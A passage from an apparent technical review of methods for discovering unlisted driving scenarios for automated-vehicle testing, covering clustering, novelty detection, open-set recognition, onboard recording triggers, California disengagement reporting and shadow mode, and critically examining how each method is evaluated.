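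The choice of algorithm also affects what happens to a recording unlike any other. Langner and colleagues used k-medoids, which picks a typical segment as the centre of each group and assigns every other segment to the nearest centre. They chose it partly because outliers do not disturb it. This is a drawback when looking for new types, because the algorithm puts a strange segment into the nearest ordinary group, where it looks like a poor example of a familiar type. Hierarchical clustering, which Kerber and Weber used, can leave such a segment in its own group if merging stops early enough. DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, leaves isolated points unassigned. Weber and colleagues also tested DBSCAN and found that it agreed with their labels much less than the other methods did.

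A grouping can also become outdated. Ramdhan and colleagues point out that some clustering methods need retraining and more data before they can extract a class that was absent from their training, which can become very expensive. A fleet using such a method would have to repeat this work when it enters a new city, and the old groups might change.

### A score that rewards the old list

Weber and colleagues clustered 369 encounters between two vehicles at the Bendplatz junction. They checked the clusters against an earlier rule-based program, written specifically for this junction, that gave each encounter one of ten labels. They assigned each cluster its most common label, and the score was the share of encounters whose own label matched their cluster's. Putting all 369 encounters in one cluster scores 35%, because 130 of them are cases of one vehicle following another. With hierarchical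 clustering, the score rose by about 20% between four and five clusters and levelled off at 84% from 41 clusters onwards.

With 20 groups, the score was 76%. One group of 49 encounters contained 48 in which one vehicle stays on its road while the other turns off, and one case of following. The team suspects the algorithm put the following case there because its drivers moved about unusually within their lane. A group of 26 scored only 35% because it mixed following with several kinds of turning, but the algorithm separated these almost perfectly when the team raised the number of groups to 32. Nine of the 20 groups contained only one label, but together they held just 79 of the 369 encounters.

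These figures measure how well clustering reproduces a list that experts had already written. Suppose 12 of the encounters were cases of "Wave to Go", the entry in the old General Motors list in which a driver stops and waves another car out. The ten rules have no such label, so they might label five of these as following, four as turning and three as crossing. An algorithm that puts all 12 in one group has found a new type, but it is scored as five correct and seven wrong, which lowers its total by about two percentage points. It would lose nothing if it instead spread the 12 among the existing groups according to their rule-based labels.

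The score also misses novelty because Weber and colleagues put outliers, such as illegal U-turns, under a single label, "Special". A group made up only of U-turns counts as correct, but so does one that mixes U-turns with other outliers, so the score can't be used to tell a distinct scenario type from a mixture of unusual encounters. The score also rises towards 100% as the number of groups approaches the number of encounters, because a group of one can contain only one label. The point where it levels off, at 41 groups, depends on the ten labels and the way encounters are described, so it is weak evidence of how many kinds of encounter the junction has.

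Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-based labels are not the ground truth, so some apparent errors may be correct and some apparent successes wrong. They presumably used the labels because nothing better was available, and agreement with them does show that the groups are not arbitrary. But they say they want to find test scenarios that experts could not have anticipated, and high agreement with the labels is not evidence that the clustering found any.

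Clustering is often tested only on scenario types that people have already defined. Ries describes a comparison by Erdogan and colleagues of three ways to find manoeuvres on multi-lane roads: rules, a classifier trained on labelled examples, and clustering. The classifier had better precision and clustering had better recall, but the team had defined all the manoeuvres beforehand. Ries tested the thesis's method on a simulated dataset and on a recording of a real urban junction. Because somebody scripted the simulated scenarios, the right grouping is known in advance, but the dataset can't contain a type that nobody thought of.

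Langner, Kerber, Weber and their colleagues also inspected some of their groups by eye, which doesn't depend on labels. Kerber and colleagues overlaid the paths of every vehicle in a group and checked whether they formed a clear pattern. This can expose a group that makes no sense, but the plots show only movement. A reviewer would see one car stop and another pull out, without seeing the wave.

### Guiding the clusters with expert knowledge

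Roßberg and colleagues doubted that clustering could work on motorway data without expert knowledge, so they tested it both ways. They used 16,768 highD segments in which a vehicle goes from keeping its lane to changing lane. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, turned each segment into a list of numbers and replaced that list with the nearest of 64 learned reference lists. Segments with the same reference list form a group.

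In the first run, the network only had to rebuild the vehicles' paths. In the second, it also had to use the compressed version to predict which of ten types of behaviour change the hand-written rules had found and how strongly each neighbouring vehicle influenced the ego vehicle. The influence values came from a formula in which vehicles repel one another like people in a crowd.

The team then made 50 altered copies of recorded segments by adding a car that was far from the ego vehicle, drove at constant speed and affected nobody. A good grouping should put each copy with its original. The method did so in 6.8% of cases without expert knowledge and 56.8% with it. (The percentages fit 3 and 25 out of 44, presumably because only some of the 50 originals were in the training data.) Two standard algorithms applied to the network's compressed descriptions also improved with expert knowledge,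 but only to 18.2% and 25.0%.

This test is harder to dismiss than a score against labels, because the right answer follows from how the team made the copies. It also shows how easily clustering a log could produce a "new" type by accident. Without guidance, a car that did nothing caused more than 90% of segments to change groups, much as the side of the third car decided the groups in the invented example. An engineer who found an unfamiliar cluster in such a result would have good reason to suspect that an irrelevant vehicle had caused it. Even with guidance, more than 40% of the altered copies changed groups.

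The second measure was how far each group mixed the ten behaviour types, in bits of entropy, where 0 means that a group holds a single type and 3.32 means that all ten are equally likely. The average fell from 3.01 to 1.24, which is equivalent to going from eight equally common types per group to between two and three. This result deserves less weight because the team measured the mixture with the same predictor that it had trained to recognise the ten types in the second run. In the first run, the weight on that training was zero, so unless the team trained the predictor separately, its output would have been close to guessing and the entropy would have been high whatever the groups contained.

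Roßberg and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge is indispensable here because the dataset varies too little for clustering to work reliably on its own. This may well be right for a few motorway sites, but a large and varied fleet log might need less guidance. The guidance they used pulls together segments that share one of ten known types, which makes it harder for a type that cuts across them to form a group. With 64 groups for ten types, there is still room to find subdivisions within a type. The influence formula limits discovery less because it directs the network's attention to particular vehicles without specifying what kinds of scenario exist.

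### Whether a new type has turned up

None of the four teams names a scenario type that was missing from expert lists. Kerber and colleagues give the example of a group in which a driver in the left lane catches up with another car, which then moves right and lets the driver pass. Langner and colleagues show three groups, which are straight country roads, steep hairpin bends and fast motorway stretches. The motorway group includes a segment that was no longer on a motorway, because the digital map still listed it under its old classification. In summarizing the thesis's findings, Ries reports the number and frequency of the scenarios in the recordings and concludes that there are far fewer scenarios than recorded sequences, but doesn't mention a newly discovered type.

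The results are still useful to someone building a catalogue. Langner's groups come with ranges and a total length. One group covers sharp bends on flat village roads with a limit of 30 or 50 km/h, which make up only 2,649 m of the 8,432 km recorded, so a test manager can see where to collect more. Weber's group of 26 mixed encounters split at a finer setting, which shows how clustering can divide a group that is too broad. But these splits depend on how vehicles move, so they would not separate cut-ins by the low, empty trailers in the earlier example from other cut-ins.

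These studies may be too small to count against the idea. Three of them used drone recordings from a handful of sites, and Langner's 115 drives were collected for one cruise control system. A scenario type that occurs once every 10,000 km would appear about once in Langner's data, and one example can't form a group. Larger logs would help with this, but they would not recover what the cutting rules discard, such as the single-lane emergency stops in highD. They would also add nothing to a description that contains only positions and speeds, so the lorry loaded with traffic lights would still be grouped with the other lorries.

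The claim that clustering finds scenario types experts overlook could be tested directly without a larger log. Experts could list every type they expect at a junction before anyone looks at the recordings. Other experts, who had not seen the list, could then name the groups that the clustering produced, and any names missing from the list would be discoveries. Engineers could also remove one known type from the rules and the training data and check whether it reappeared as a separate group. Neither Weber and colleagues nor the other three teams ran either test, so the claim remains plausible but untested.

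Such a test would have to look closely at the smallest groups. At 20 groups, Weber's two smallest had two and four encounters. The encounters within each group all had the same label, so both groups counted as perfect. Some of those encounters may be ordinary and some may be the kind of case the method was meant to find, but a score based on the ten labels doesn't distinguish between them.

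## How does software decide that a recorded situation is new?

Novelty detection software scores each new recording by how badly it fits a set of known recordings, such as those engineers have already used to test a vehicle. Engineers then review the recordings that score above a threshold. Clustering instead sorts a whole log into groups, and many clustering algorithms put a single strange recording into an ordinary group.

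### Reconstruction error

In *Estimating the Uniqueness of Test Scenarios derived from Recorded Real-World-Driving-Data using Autoencoders*, Langner, Bach and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder on known scenarios. They described each scenario by whether a car was ahead and by the road's curvature, slope, speed limit and urban or rural setting, all recorded throughout the scenario.

In an autoencoder, an encoder f compresses a recording x into a shorter list of numbers, from which a decoder g rebuilds it. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction error on the known scenarios small:

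error(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The network's error on a scenario is the sum of the squared differences between the original values and the rebuilt ones. The network rebuilds each scenario from a short list of numbers. Because that list has room only for the patterns in the training data, the network should rebuild an unfamiliar scenario badly. Langner and colleagues treated a scenario as unknown if its error exceeded a set threshold. They proposed adding such scenarios to the training data and retraining the network, so that similar ones would count as known afterwards.

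Suppose each recording consists of a speed in m/s and a gap in metres. Known drivers travel at 20 to 40 m/s and keep two seconds behind the car ahead, so the gap is always twice the speed and their recordings lie on a line. An autoencoder that can store only one number per recording learns this line and stores a position along it. It rebuilds a speed of 30 with a gap of 60 exactly. It rebuilds a speed of 30 with a gap of 15, which is a dangerous half-second, as the nearest point on the line, a speed of 12 with a gap of 24. The squared error is 18² + 9² = 405, so the software flags the recording. But a speed of 60 with a gap of 120 also has an error of 0, although no known driver went faster than 40. An autoencoder can therefore miss a new scenario that follows the same pattern as the old ones.

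### Distance in an embedding

Another approach is to place all recordings in an embedding and flag those that lie far from the known ones. Which recordings are flagged depends on how the embedding arranges them. In *Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space*, Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) used expert knowledge to arrange the embedding. They worked only with road layouts, as black-and-white overhead images of 100 m by 100 m areas, which they generated from OpenStreetMap, a public map.

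For each image, software also built a graph of how the lanes connect, up to the first junction within five seconds' drive. The team treated two layouts as similar if their graphs had the same structure, whatever the shape of the roads. They then trained the network on triplets, each consisting of an anchor image, a positive example with the same graph and a negative example with a different one. The triplet loss is

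L = max(α + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative), 0)

where d is the squared distance in the embedding and α is a margin. If α is 1, the positive example is 0.5 away and the negative 0.8 away, the loss is 0.7. Training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away until the negative is at least 1 farther from the anchor than the positive is. The network also had to rebuild the anchor image, so that roads of similar shape would lie close together within each type.

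The team prefers angle-based outlier detection, which scores a new image by measuring the directions from its point in the embedding to the known points. The angles between these directions vary widely if known points surround the new one, but vary little if it is far outside them, because the known points then all lie in roughly the same direction.

In the test, the known set contained only motorway images, and images of rural and inner-city roads counted as new. Wurst and colleagues measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen new image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best networks reached 0.956 with the angle method. The same network without the triplet loss reached 0.784, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on motorways reached 0.855.

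The comparison favours the embedding, because its network had trained on about 70,000 images that included the rural and city ones. Those images were new to the outlier detector but not to the embedding network, while the competing autoencoder had trained only on motorways. Wurst and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a network trained once on a large map needs no retraining when the known set changes. That is a fair argument for road layouts, because a map shows roads that no test vehicle has visited, but there is no such map of everything that drivers and pedestrians might do. Wurst and colleagues also concede that software could find new layouts by comparing the graphs directly, although this would ignore the shape of the roads.

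*Expert-LaSTS* (Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) added the path of the ego vehicle. With all margins set to 1, training aimed for a squared distance between 0 and 1 for two scenarios with the same layout and route, depending on how similar their speeds and accelerations are. The squared distance should be at least 2 for scenarios with the same layout but different routes, and at least 3 for those with different layouts.

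The data came from a traffic simulator, which ran a six-second drive at each of about 70,000 map locations. The team removed each group of scenarios in turn from the known set and used AUC to measure how well the method detected that group as new. They did this at three levels of detail: broad categories such as roundabouts, 704 distinct layouts, and 2,330 distinct routes.

| What the outlier detector worked on | New category | New layout | New route |
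|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image and path | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.487 |
| Embedding from a plain autoencoder | 0.786 | 0.628 | 0.641 |
| Embedding from a classifier of layouts and routes | 0.975 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Embedding with the expert hierarchy | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

The same detector does no better than chance on the raw data but very well on the expert embedding. However, the scores partly measure agreement with the experts, because the same graphs and routes defined both the distances in training and the groups in the test. The team apparently left each group out of the known set but not out of the network's training.

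How well the method detects each kind of new scenario depends on which pairs the network learns to treat as different. The team changed only those pairs and kept the scenarios the same. When the negative examples always came from another category, the AUC for new categories rose to 0.999, but for new layouts it fell to 0.866. When they came only from the same category, the AUC for new categories dropped to 0.821.

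### From rejected scenarios to new categories

A detector flags a recording as new but does not identify the kind of scenario it shows. Open-world learning tries to turn flagged recordings into new catalogue entries. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review of the field, describes a cycle in which a model rejects unknown inputs, finds new classes among them and learns those classes without losing the old ones.

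In *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method*, Balasubramanian, Kruber and colleagues (2021) developed a rejection step for traffic scenarios. They extracted 4,480 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings, in seven classes: following a car, changing lane to the left or right, and a leading car cutting in or out on either side. Each scenario consisted of ten grids, covering about two seconds, that marked which cells around the ego vehicle were occupied.

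A neural network turned each series into features, and a random forest of 200 decision trees voted on its class. An ordinary classifier accepts whichever class gets the most votes, even if the scenario belongs to none of them. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the number of votes as a measure of fit instead. They took correctly classified scenarios of each class that the trees had not used in training, kept those with fewer than 180 votes, and fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these weak cases. For a new scenario with s votes for a class, the fit is

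P = 1 − e^(−(s/a)^c)

where a and c are the fitted scale and shape for that class. If P is below 0.5 for every class, the software labels the scenario unknown. For illustration, take a = 150 and c = 5. A scenario with 160 votes has P = 0.75, so the software accepts it. One with 120 votes has P = 0.28, so the software rejects it. The limit lies at about 139 votes.

In the main experiment, the team randomly picked four of the seven classes as known, treated the other three as unknown, and repeated this five times. The new method's average F-score, which combines precision and recall for each class, was 0.77. Rejecting any scenario whose most likely class had a probability below 0.5, according to the neural network, scored 0.642. When all seven classes were known and the unknown scenarios came from drone recordings of roundabouts, the new method scored 0.931.

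The lower figure is the better guide to how well the software would find a missing category in a fleet's ordinary driving. Six of the seven classes form mirror pairs, such as a cut-in from the left and one from the right, and 32 of the 35 ways to pick four known classes split at least one pair. The software then has to recognise a manoeuvre as new although its mirror image is known, which is much harder than telling a roundabout from a motorway. The score also fell when the team treated five classes as unknown and only two as known. But even the hardest version used classes that people had already named and labelled.

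The rest of the cycle appears in *Open-World Learning for Traffic Scenarios Categorisation* (2023):

1. The classifier either assigns a scenario to a known category or rejects it.
2. A storage buffer collects the rejected scenarios.
3. Outlier detection and clustering look for groups among them.
4. Each group becomes a new category, and the model learns it alongside the old ones.

Training a network only on new examples tends to erase what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The 2023 system therefore includes a generative model that produces artificial examples of the old categories to train the network on. The paper reports advantages over other methods on real and simulated data.

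Grouping rejected recordings can add a category that nobody had thought of, which queries can't do. But it needs several similar recordings to form a group. If a fleet meets a lorry loaded with traffic lights only once, the software may correctly reject the scene as unfamiliar but leave it in the buffer, where an engineer will find it only by looking through the leftovers. A person still has to decide whether a group is a scenario type worth testing or the result of, say, a badly aligned sensor.

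### Unknown objects in images

The detectors described so far use layouts, paths and grids, so they can't distinguish a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume from any other pedestrian. Anomaly segmentation detects unusual appearance. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel in an image, and the anomaly version also scores how poorly each pixel fits the classes the network has learned.

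A simple novelty score for a pixel is one minus the highest class probability the network gives it. If the network gives a pixel 0.97 for "road", the score is 0.03. If it gives 0.40 for "road", 0.35 for "car" and 0.25 for "person", the score is 0.60. Software can draw the scores over the image as a heat map, where a mattress on the road should appear as a red patch on a blue background.

The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) covers several image datasets for this task, including LostAndFound, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes. Some use real photographs, while Fishyscapes also includes synthetic scenes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares methods on LostAndFound images, RoadAnomaly and others.

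A more recent benchmark, *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026), extends the task to three dimensions. It contains 52 real driving scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The training scenes contain only known classes, while the validation and test scenes also contain unknown objects, labelled as a single outlier class. Anomaly segmentation requires finding the parts of a scene that belong to no known class. Open-set semantic segmentation also requires the right label for everything else. The second task is closer to what a vehicle needs, because a detector that flags half the road as anomalous could find every unknown object and still be useless.

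All unknown objects in DriveOSS share one label, so a method can do well on it without separating a mattress from a deer. DriveOSS therefore covers the rejection step of open-world learning but not the discovery of new classes. Pixel scores can also miss unusual combinations of familiar objects. With the lorry carrying traffic lights, a network could label both the lorry and the lights correctly and with high confidence, and the heat map would show no anomaly. The same applies to the driver who stops and waves another car into danger, because drivers and cars are both familiar.

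### Setting the threshold

AUC measures how well a score ranks recordings, but an engineer still has to choose the threshold above which someone reviews them. Engineers usually have no examples of unknown scenarios, so they have to set the threshold using known ones. A common method is to score known recordings that the model did not train on and place the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of known recordings will then raise a false alarm, but the share of new scenarios that the detector misses remains unknown.

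The limit of 0.5 that Balasubramanian and colleagues used works in a similar way. The Weibull curve describes only known scenarios with fewer than 180 votes, so a value below 0.5 means fewer votes than about half of these weak cases. If 20% of known cut-ins get fewer than 180 votes, the software will reject roughly 10% of all cut-ins. Several other limits worked about equally well, but the team compared them on test data that included the unknown classes, and an engineer with a new log doesn't have such data. They set aside only about 450 scenarios for fitting the curves, or some 64 per class, and used only the weak cases among them, so each curve is probably based on few examples.

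False alarms matter more as logs grow. Suppose 100 recordings in a million are new, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the known ones, or about 50,000. Fewer than two in every thousand flagged recordings are then new. In a test with equal numbers of new and known recordings, such as the roundabout experiment, the same detector would look excellent, with 18 of every 19 flags correct. Bogdoll, in a 2025 dissertation on anomaly detection for automated vehicles, points out that rare anomalies appear more often as fleets grow. The number of false alarms also grows unless somebody raises the detector's threshold.

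### New to which description

A high score means that a recording differs from the known ones in the features the detector receives. Anything unusual that those features don't capture doesn't affect the score.

| Input to the detector | What can raise the score | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the road layout | An unfamiliar junction | Any road user |
| Road layout and ego path | A rare route or a hard stop | A pedestrian to whom the ego vehicle does not react |
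| Grid of occupied cells | Vehicles in unusual positions | What the vehicles are or carry |
| Class probabilities for each pixel | An object of no known class | A strange combination of known objects |

The 2021 layout detector would give a junction the same score whether it was quiet or had a man walking backwards across it. Expert-LaSTS also uses the ego vehicle's path, which changes if the driver brakes for the man. Wurst and colleagues considered the ego vehicle's movement sufficient to represent a scenario, but they name other road users as a possible extension. Without that extension, the method cannot distinguish a near miss that the driver never notices from an ordinary drive, and neither can a rule based on the driver's reactions.

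Engineers can run several detectors side by side and review everything that any of them flags. This covers more kinds of novelty, but each detector adds its own false alarms. The detectors also miss anything absent from all their inputs, such as a siren in a log without sound.

### Unusual, hazardous and handled badly

Engineers often search for unusual scenarios because they expect them to be hazardous or to expose faults, but a scenario can have any one of these three properties without the others. Here, a scenario is hazardous if a collision will soon happen unless somebody acts. The definition in ISO 21448 also takes the system's own behaviour into account.

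A situation can be unusual, hazardous or badly handled without being either of the others. A trailer carrying a fibreglass whale on the far side of a divided motorway is unusual, but it endangers nobody and the system drives past it normally. A car ahead braking hard in dense traffic is hazardous, but this happens every day and a competent system stops in time. A system that brakes for the shadow of a bridge on an empty road has handled the situation badly, although the shadow is ordinary and nobody is behind to hit the car.

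The distinction affects which gap in a catalogue a search can fill. Unusual recordings are good candidates for a category that nobody listed. When a category mixes successes with failures, as when a few of the cut-ins involve low trailers, the search has to include recordings that look normal. A novelty detector based on vehicle paths would give most of the trailers low scores.

How often novelty and failure coincide therefore has to be measured, and the experiments on layouts and motorway manoeuvres couldn't measure it because they included no driving system. The closest attempt is SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) built to monitor a neural network that drives a car. It estimates the network's confidence while driving and aims to predict dangerous misbehaviour early enough for the vehicle to react. Their premise is that unfamiliar conditions make misbehaviour more likely.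 Balasubramanian and colleagues found a small hint of the same link in a test on handwritten digits. Their method wrongly rejected some digits as unknown, and they note that some of these were so oddly written that it might be hard to assign the right class.

To measure how much novelty and failure overlap in a fleet log, engineers would need to record where the driving system failed and compare those failures with the novelty scores. They would have to report both the share of flagged recordings that contain failures and the share of failures that were flagged. Suppose a system fails in 1,000 of 100,000 recordings, and a novelty detector flags 2,000 recordings, of which 200 contain failures. A flagged recording is then ten times as likely to contain a failure as a randomly chosen one, which makes the detector a useful filter, but it scored the other 800 recordings with failures as ordinary.

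## How does a vehicle decide which moments to record?

Queries, clustering and novelty detection all search saved recordings. The computer in a customer's car overwrites most driving data soon after recording it, so an onboard rule determines which data engineers can later search.

### Why most sensor data is lost

The main obstacle is the volume of data. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing compressed video at 5 megabits per second. Together they produce 5 megabytes per second, or 18 gigabytes per hour. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce 18 petabytes a day, nearly all of it showing uneventful driving. Test fleets have less trouble because their vehicles return to a depot where staff can copy the data.

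A customer's car typically keeps only the last minute or so of data in a buffer and writes new data over the oldest. A rule or small model on the vehicle, called a trigger, checks for certain moments. When it detects one, the computer copies the buffer to permanent storage, often adds the next few seconds, and uploads the clip later.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules for automated vehicles, requires test vehicles to have a separate mechanism that stores the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision. The company must keep the data for three years. A collision is a clear trigger for recording, but most moments that would improve a catalogue don't end in one. Engineers therefore also look for moments when a human takes over from the software, or when a human driver does something the software would not have done.

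### What disengagement reports contain

A test driver who takes over marks a moment that may be worth studying, without any extra work. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year, and researchers have studied the published reports ever since. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists the nine fields in a report. Six cover the company, its permit, the date, the vehicle, whether it can operate without a driver and whether one was present. The other three are the type of road, who ended automated driving (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a free-text description of the cause.

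Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, studied 14,282 disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020. Three student workers marked causes and effects in sample descriptions, and the team trained a language model on these examples to find causes and effects in the rest. Test drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements. More than 75% resulted from errors in the system's own perception, localization and mapping, planning or control. If both shares refer to the same reports, then in at least 55% a driver stepped in because of a system error.

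The team first removed descriptions of fewer than five words. It also removed entries from Apple and Uber in which drivers had taken over and the companies had repeated the same text. Drivers probably began an even larger share of all the disengagements that companies filed than of those that remained, and the share with a known cause was probably smaller.

Ward analysed the 2023 reports, which contain 6,584 disengagements but only 312 distinct descriptions, so companies used each description about 21 times on average. Ward grouped the 312 descriptions by topic into eight clusters. The largest cluster accounts for 3,566 disengagements, of which 1,926 followed a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

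These clusters group descriptions by wording rather than by scene. Companies write their descriptions from templates, which are visible in Ward's word counts. In one cluster, "pedal", "pressed" and "velocity" each occur 76 times, the sum of the 41 occurrences of "accelerator" and the 35 of "brake". This looks like a stock sentence about a driver pressing one pedal or the other. A company that files thousands of reports from a few templates can therefore determine which cluster is largest.

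The reports for 2025 differ greatly between companies. The figures below come from Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group that used them to argue against Uber's plan to run robotaxis with Nuro's technology.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

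The averages follow from the counts. The three companies' 4.7 million miles fit within the total of more than 9 million in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That announcement supports the overall scale, but it gives no figures for individual companies, so it can't confirm each row.

According to the same announcement, the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Each company chooses its own test roads and tells its drivers how cautious to be. The reports also leave out simulation, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, the licence for commercial service. This last exclusion matters most for Waymo. Waymo reports driving millions of miles a week in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so a year of its reported testing may equal a week or two of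 service.

Drivers' marks supply few scenarios. Zoox's drivers marked 20 moments in 1.2 million miles. Nuro's drivers marked 244 in an eighth of that distance, but the higher rate could reflect harder roads, weaker software or more cautious drivers.

### Why the texts seldom yield a scenario

To rebuild a cut-in for simulation, an engineer needs at least the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them. None of the nine fields contains this information. In 2015, Volkswagen described one disengagement as "Planner not ready", and in 2017 Waymo attributed another to "a software discrepancy". Neither description mentions another road user.

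For *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) needed realistic situations for comparing ways to control a vehicle remotely, but most disengagement reports allowed only a limited reconstruction. They therefore took the causes from an analysis of the reports and found matching scenes in other publications. That analysis attributed 708 of the 2,629 disengagements reported between December 2020 and November 2021 to object detection and 669 to path planning, though Brecht and colleagues note that such counts depend heavily on the method of analysis. Ward cites another team that tried to turn reports up to 2022 into virtual tests and found many of the reports repetitive or too sparse.

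The reports show which part of the software a company blamed, in the company's own words. The scene itself is in the company's fleet log. Mining that log could yield a scenario, but outsiders don't have the log.

### What California now requires

California has dropped this kind of reporting under new rules, announced on 28 April 2026 in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Commenters on the draft had also argued that it could lead to burdensome overreporting of harmless events.

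Under the new rules, companies must report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the order defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. The definition includes degraded performance. Companies must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The monthly reporting requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of the announcement.

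Each report must include the time, the coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 m) and an explanation of the cause that a non-technical person can understand. The company has to supply data from before the event only if the DMV asks for it. This data can cover up to 30 seconds and include distances, speeds, control commands and camera footage with tracked objects, which an engineer could use to rebuild the scene.

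The new definition may leave out some of the takeovers that matter most to someone looking for missing scenarios. Suppose a driver waves another car out, the software misreads the situation and the test driver brakes. Nothing has broken, and the planner behaved as trained. Whether this is a "malfunction" depends on how broadly companies interpret degraded performance. If they interpret it narrowly, the reports will omit the cases that ISO 21448 covers.

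### Separating policy failures from other takeovers

A company with its own logs still has to work out why each driver took over. Some drivers intervene because the software chose badly, others because they were nervous or wanted to take a different turn. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated part of this work. The team, from Tsinghua University, the ride-hailing company Didi and the University of Michigan, analysed 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in a simulator.

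They were interested in failures of the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses how the vehicle moves. Their policy learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. The method assumes that a policy is likely to fail when another road user does something it rarely met in training:

1. For each nearby road user, a prediction model trained on the policy's own history generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead.
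2. The software fits a probability distribution to these positions. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the software marks the behaviour as unfamiliar.
3. The software searches the recording before the takeover for the first unfamiliar behaviour and treats it as the start of the reason. If there is none, it classes the takeover as casual.

In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up, so the software marked that moment as the start of the reason.

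To test step 3, the team treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as casual takeovers. The method correctly found no reason in 92.5% of them. In a second test, a simulated driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the policy did not take into account. The method correctly found no policy-related reason in 94.7% of 600 frames.

These rates apply to single frames, while the method searches a whole recording and stops at the first unfamiliar behaviour. A ten-second recording at two frames per second has 20 frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the method would find no false reason in only 0.925^20, or 21%, of casual takeovers. Errors in neighbouring frames probably occur together, so the real figure should be higher. Counting only objects within 20 m raised the rate per frame to 99.7%, which gives about 94% for 20 frames on the same assumption. But a car at 50 km/h covers 20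 m in less than 1.5 seconds, so a driver will often react to something farther away. The paper shows examples of correctly located reasons for real policy failures but gives no detection rate for them.

The team then retrained the policy on variations of fewer than 5% of the cases. In some runs, the road user repeated the recorded behaviour, and in others it reacted to the vehicle from the moment the reason for the takeover began. The retrained policy collided in 0% of tests with rushing pedestrians and cyclists and in 6% of tests with sudden overtaking. A policy trained by replaying the recordings collided in 45% and 42%, respectively. When the team started the variations at the moment of takeover, the policy barely improved, because the cause lay earlier. A buffer that keeps only the last second or two before a takeover would therefore lose the useful part of the recording.

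When selecting takeovers for retraining a policy, DRARL sets aside those caused by perception errors, such as the unnoticed rubbish, because a better policy wouldn't fix them, but a catalogue should include them. DRARL would also class a takeover as casual if the policy failed in a familiar situation, because it uses unfamiliarity as the sign of failure.

### When nobody is at the wheel

A driverless vehicle has no test driver to take over. Brecht and colleagues explain that it must bring itself to a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition, before its automated driving system disengages. A remote operator can then suggest a path, correct the vehicle's model of its surroundings or drive it. If the operator deletes an obstacle that the vehicle detected by mistake, an engineer can store the correction with the recording as a label for the error. California now requires monthly reports on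 driverless test vehicles that become immobilized, including how long each one was stopped, what staff did to move it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

A vehicle mostly requests help or stops in traffic when its software detects that it is having difficulty. In the disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020, drivers initiated more than four-fifths of the disengagements, so a company that removes the driver loses the person who most often noticed a problem first. A vehicle that drives past a stopped school bus without detecting a problem sends no request.

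Waymo says it uses an AI model called the Critic to detect undesirable behaviour, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, in simulation and over the millions of miles its vehicles drive each week. It argues that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Waymo does not publish the share of bad behaviour that the Critic catches. If the Critic and the driving software learned from similar data, they may overlook the same things.

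### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, driving software runs on a vehicle without controlling it, while a person drives. Tesla described this in a letter to the California DMV covering 2017, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. Tesla ran features this way on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and compared them with what the drivers did. The company said it could use data from billions of miles. It reported no disengagements for 2017 because it had not tested on California's roads in autonomous mode, as the state defined it.

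One simple trigger compares the path the software planned for the next two seconds with where the car actually went. Suppose a car is following a lorry that carries traffic lights. The software detects a red light and plans to brake at 3 m/s², but the driver continues at 20 m/s. After two seconds the planned position is ½ × 3 × 2², or 6 m, behind the real one. If the trigger's threshold is 4 m, the computer saves the clip.

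Looking for disagreements between the software and the human driver caught the lorries carrying traffic lights without anyone having to think of them first. Queries, clustering and novelty scores would probably have treated the scene as ordinary. A disagreement also shows that the software would have behaved differently, which a recording of the driver alone can't show.

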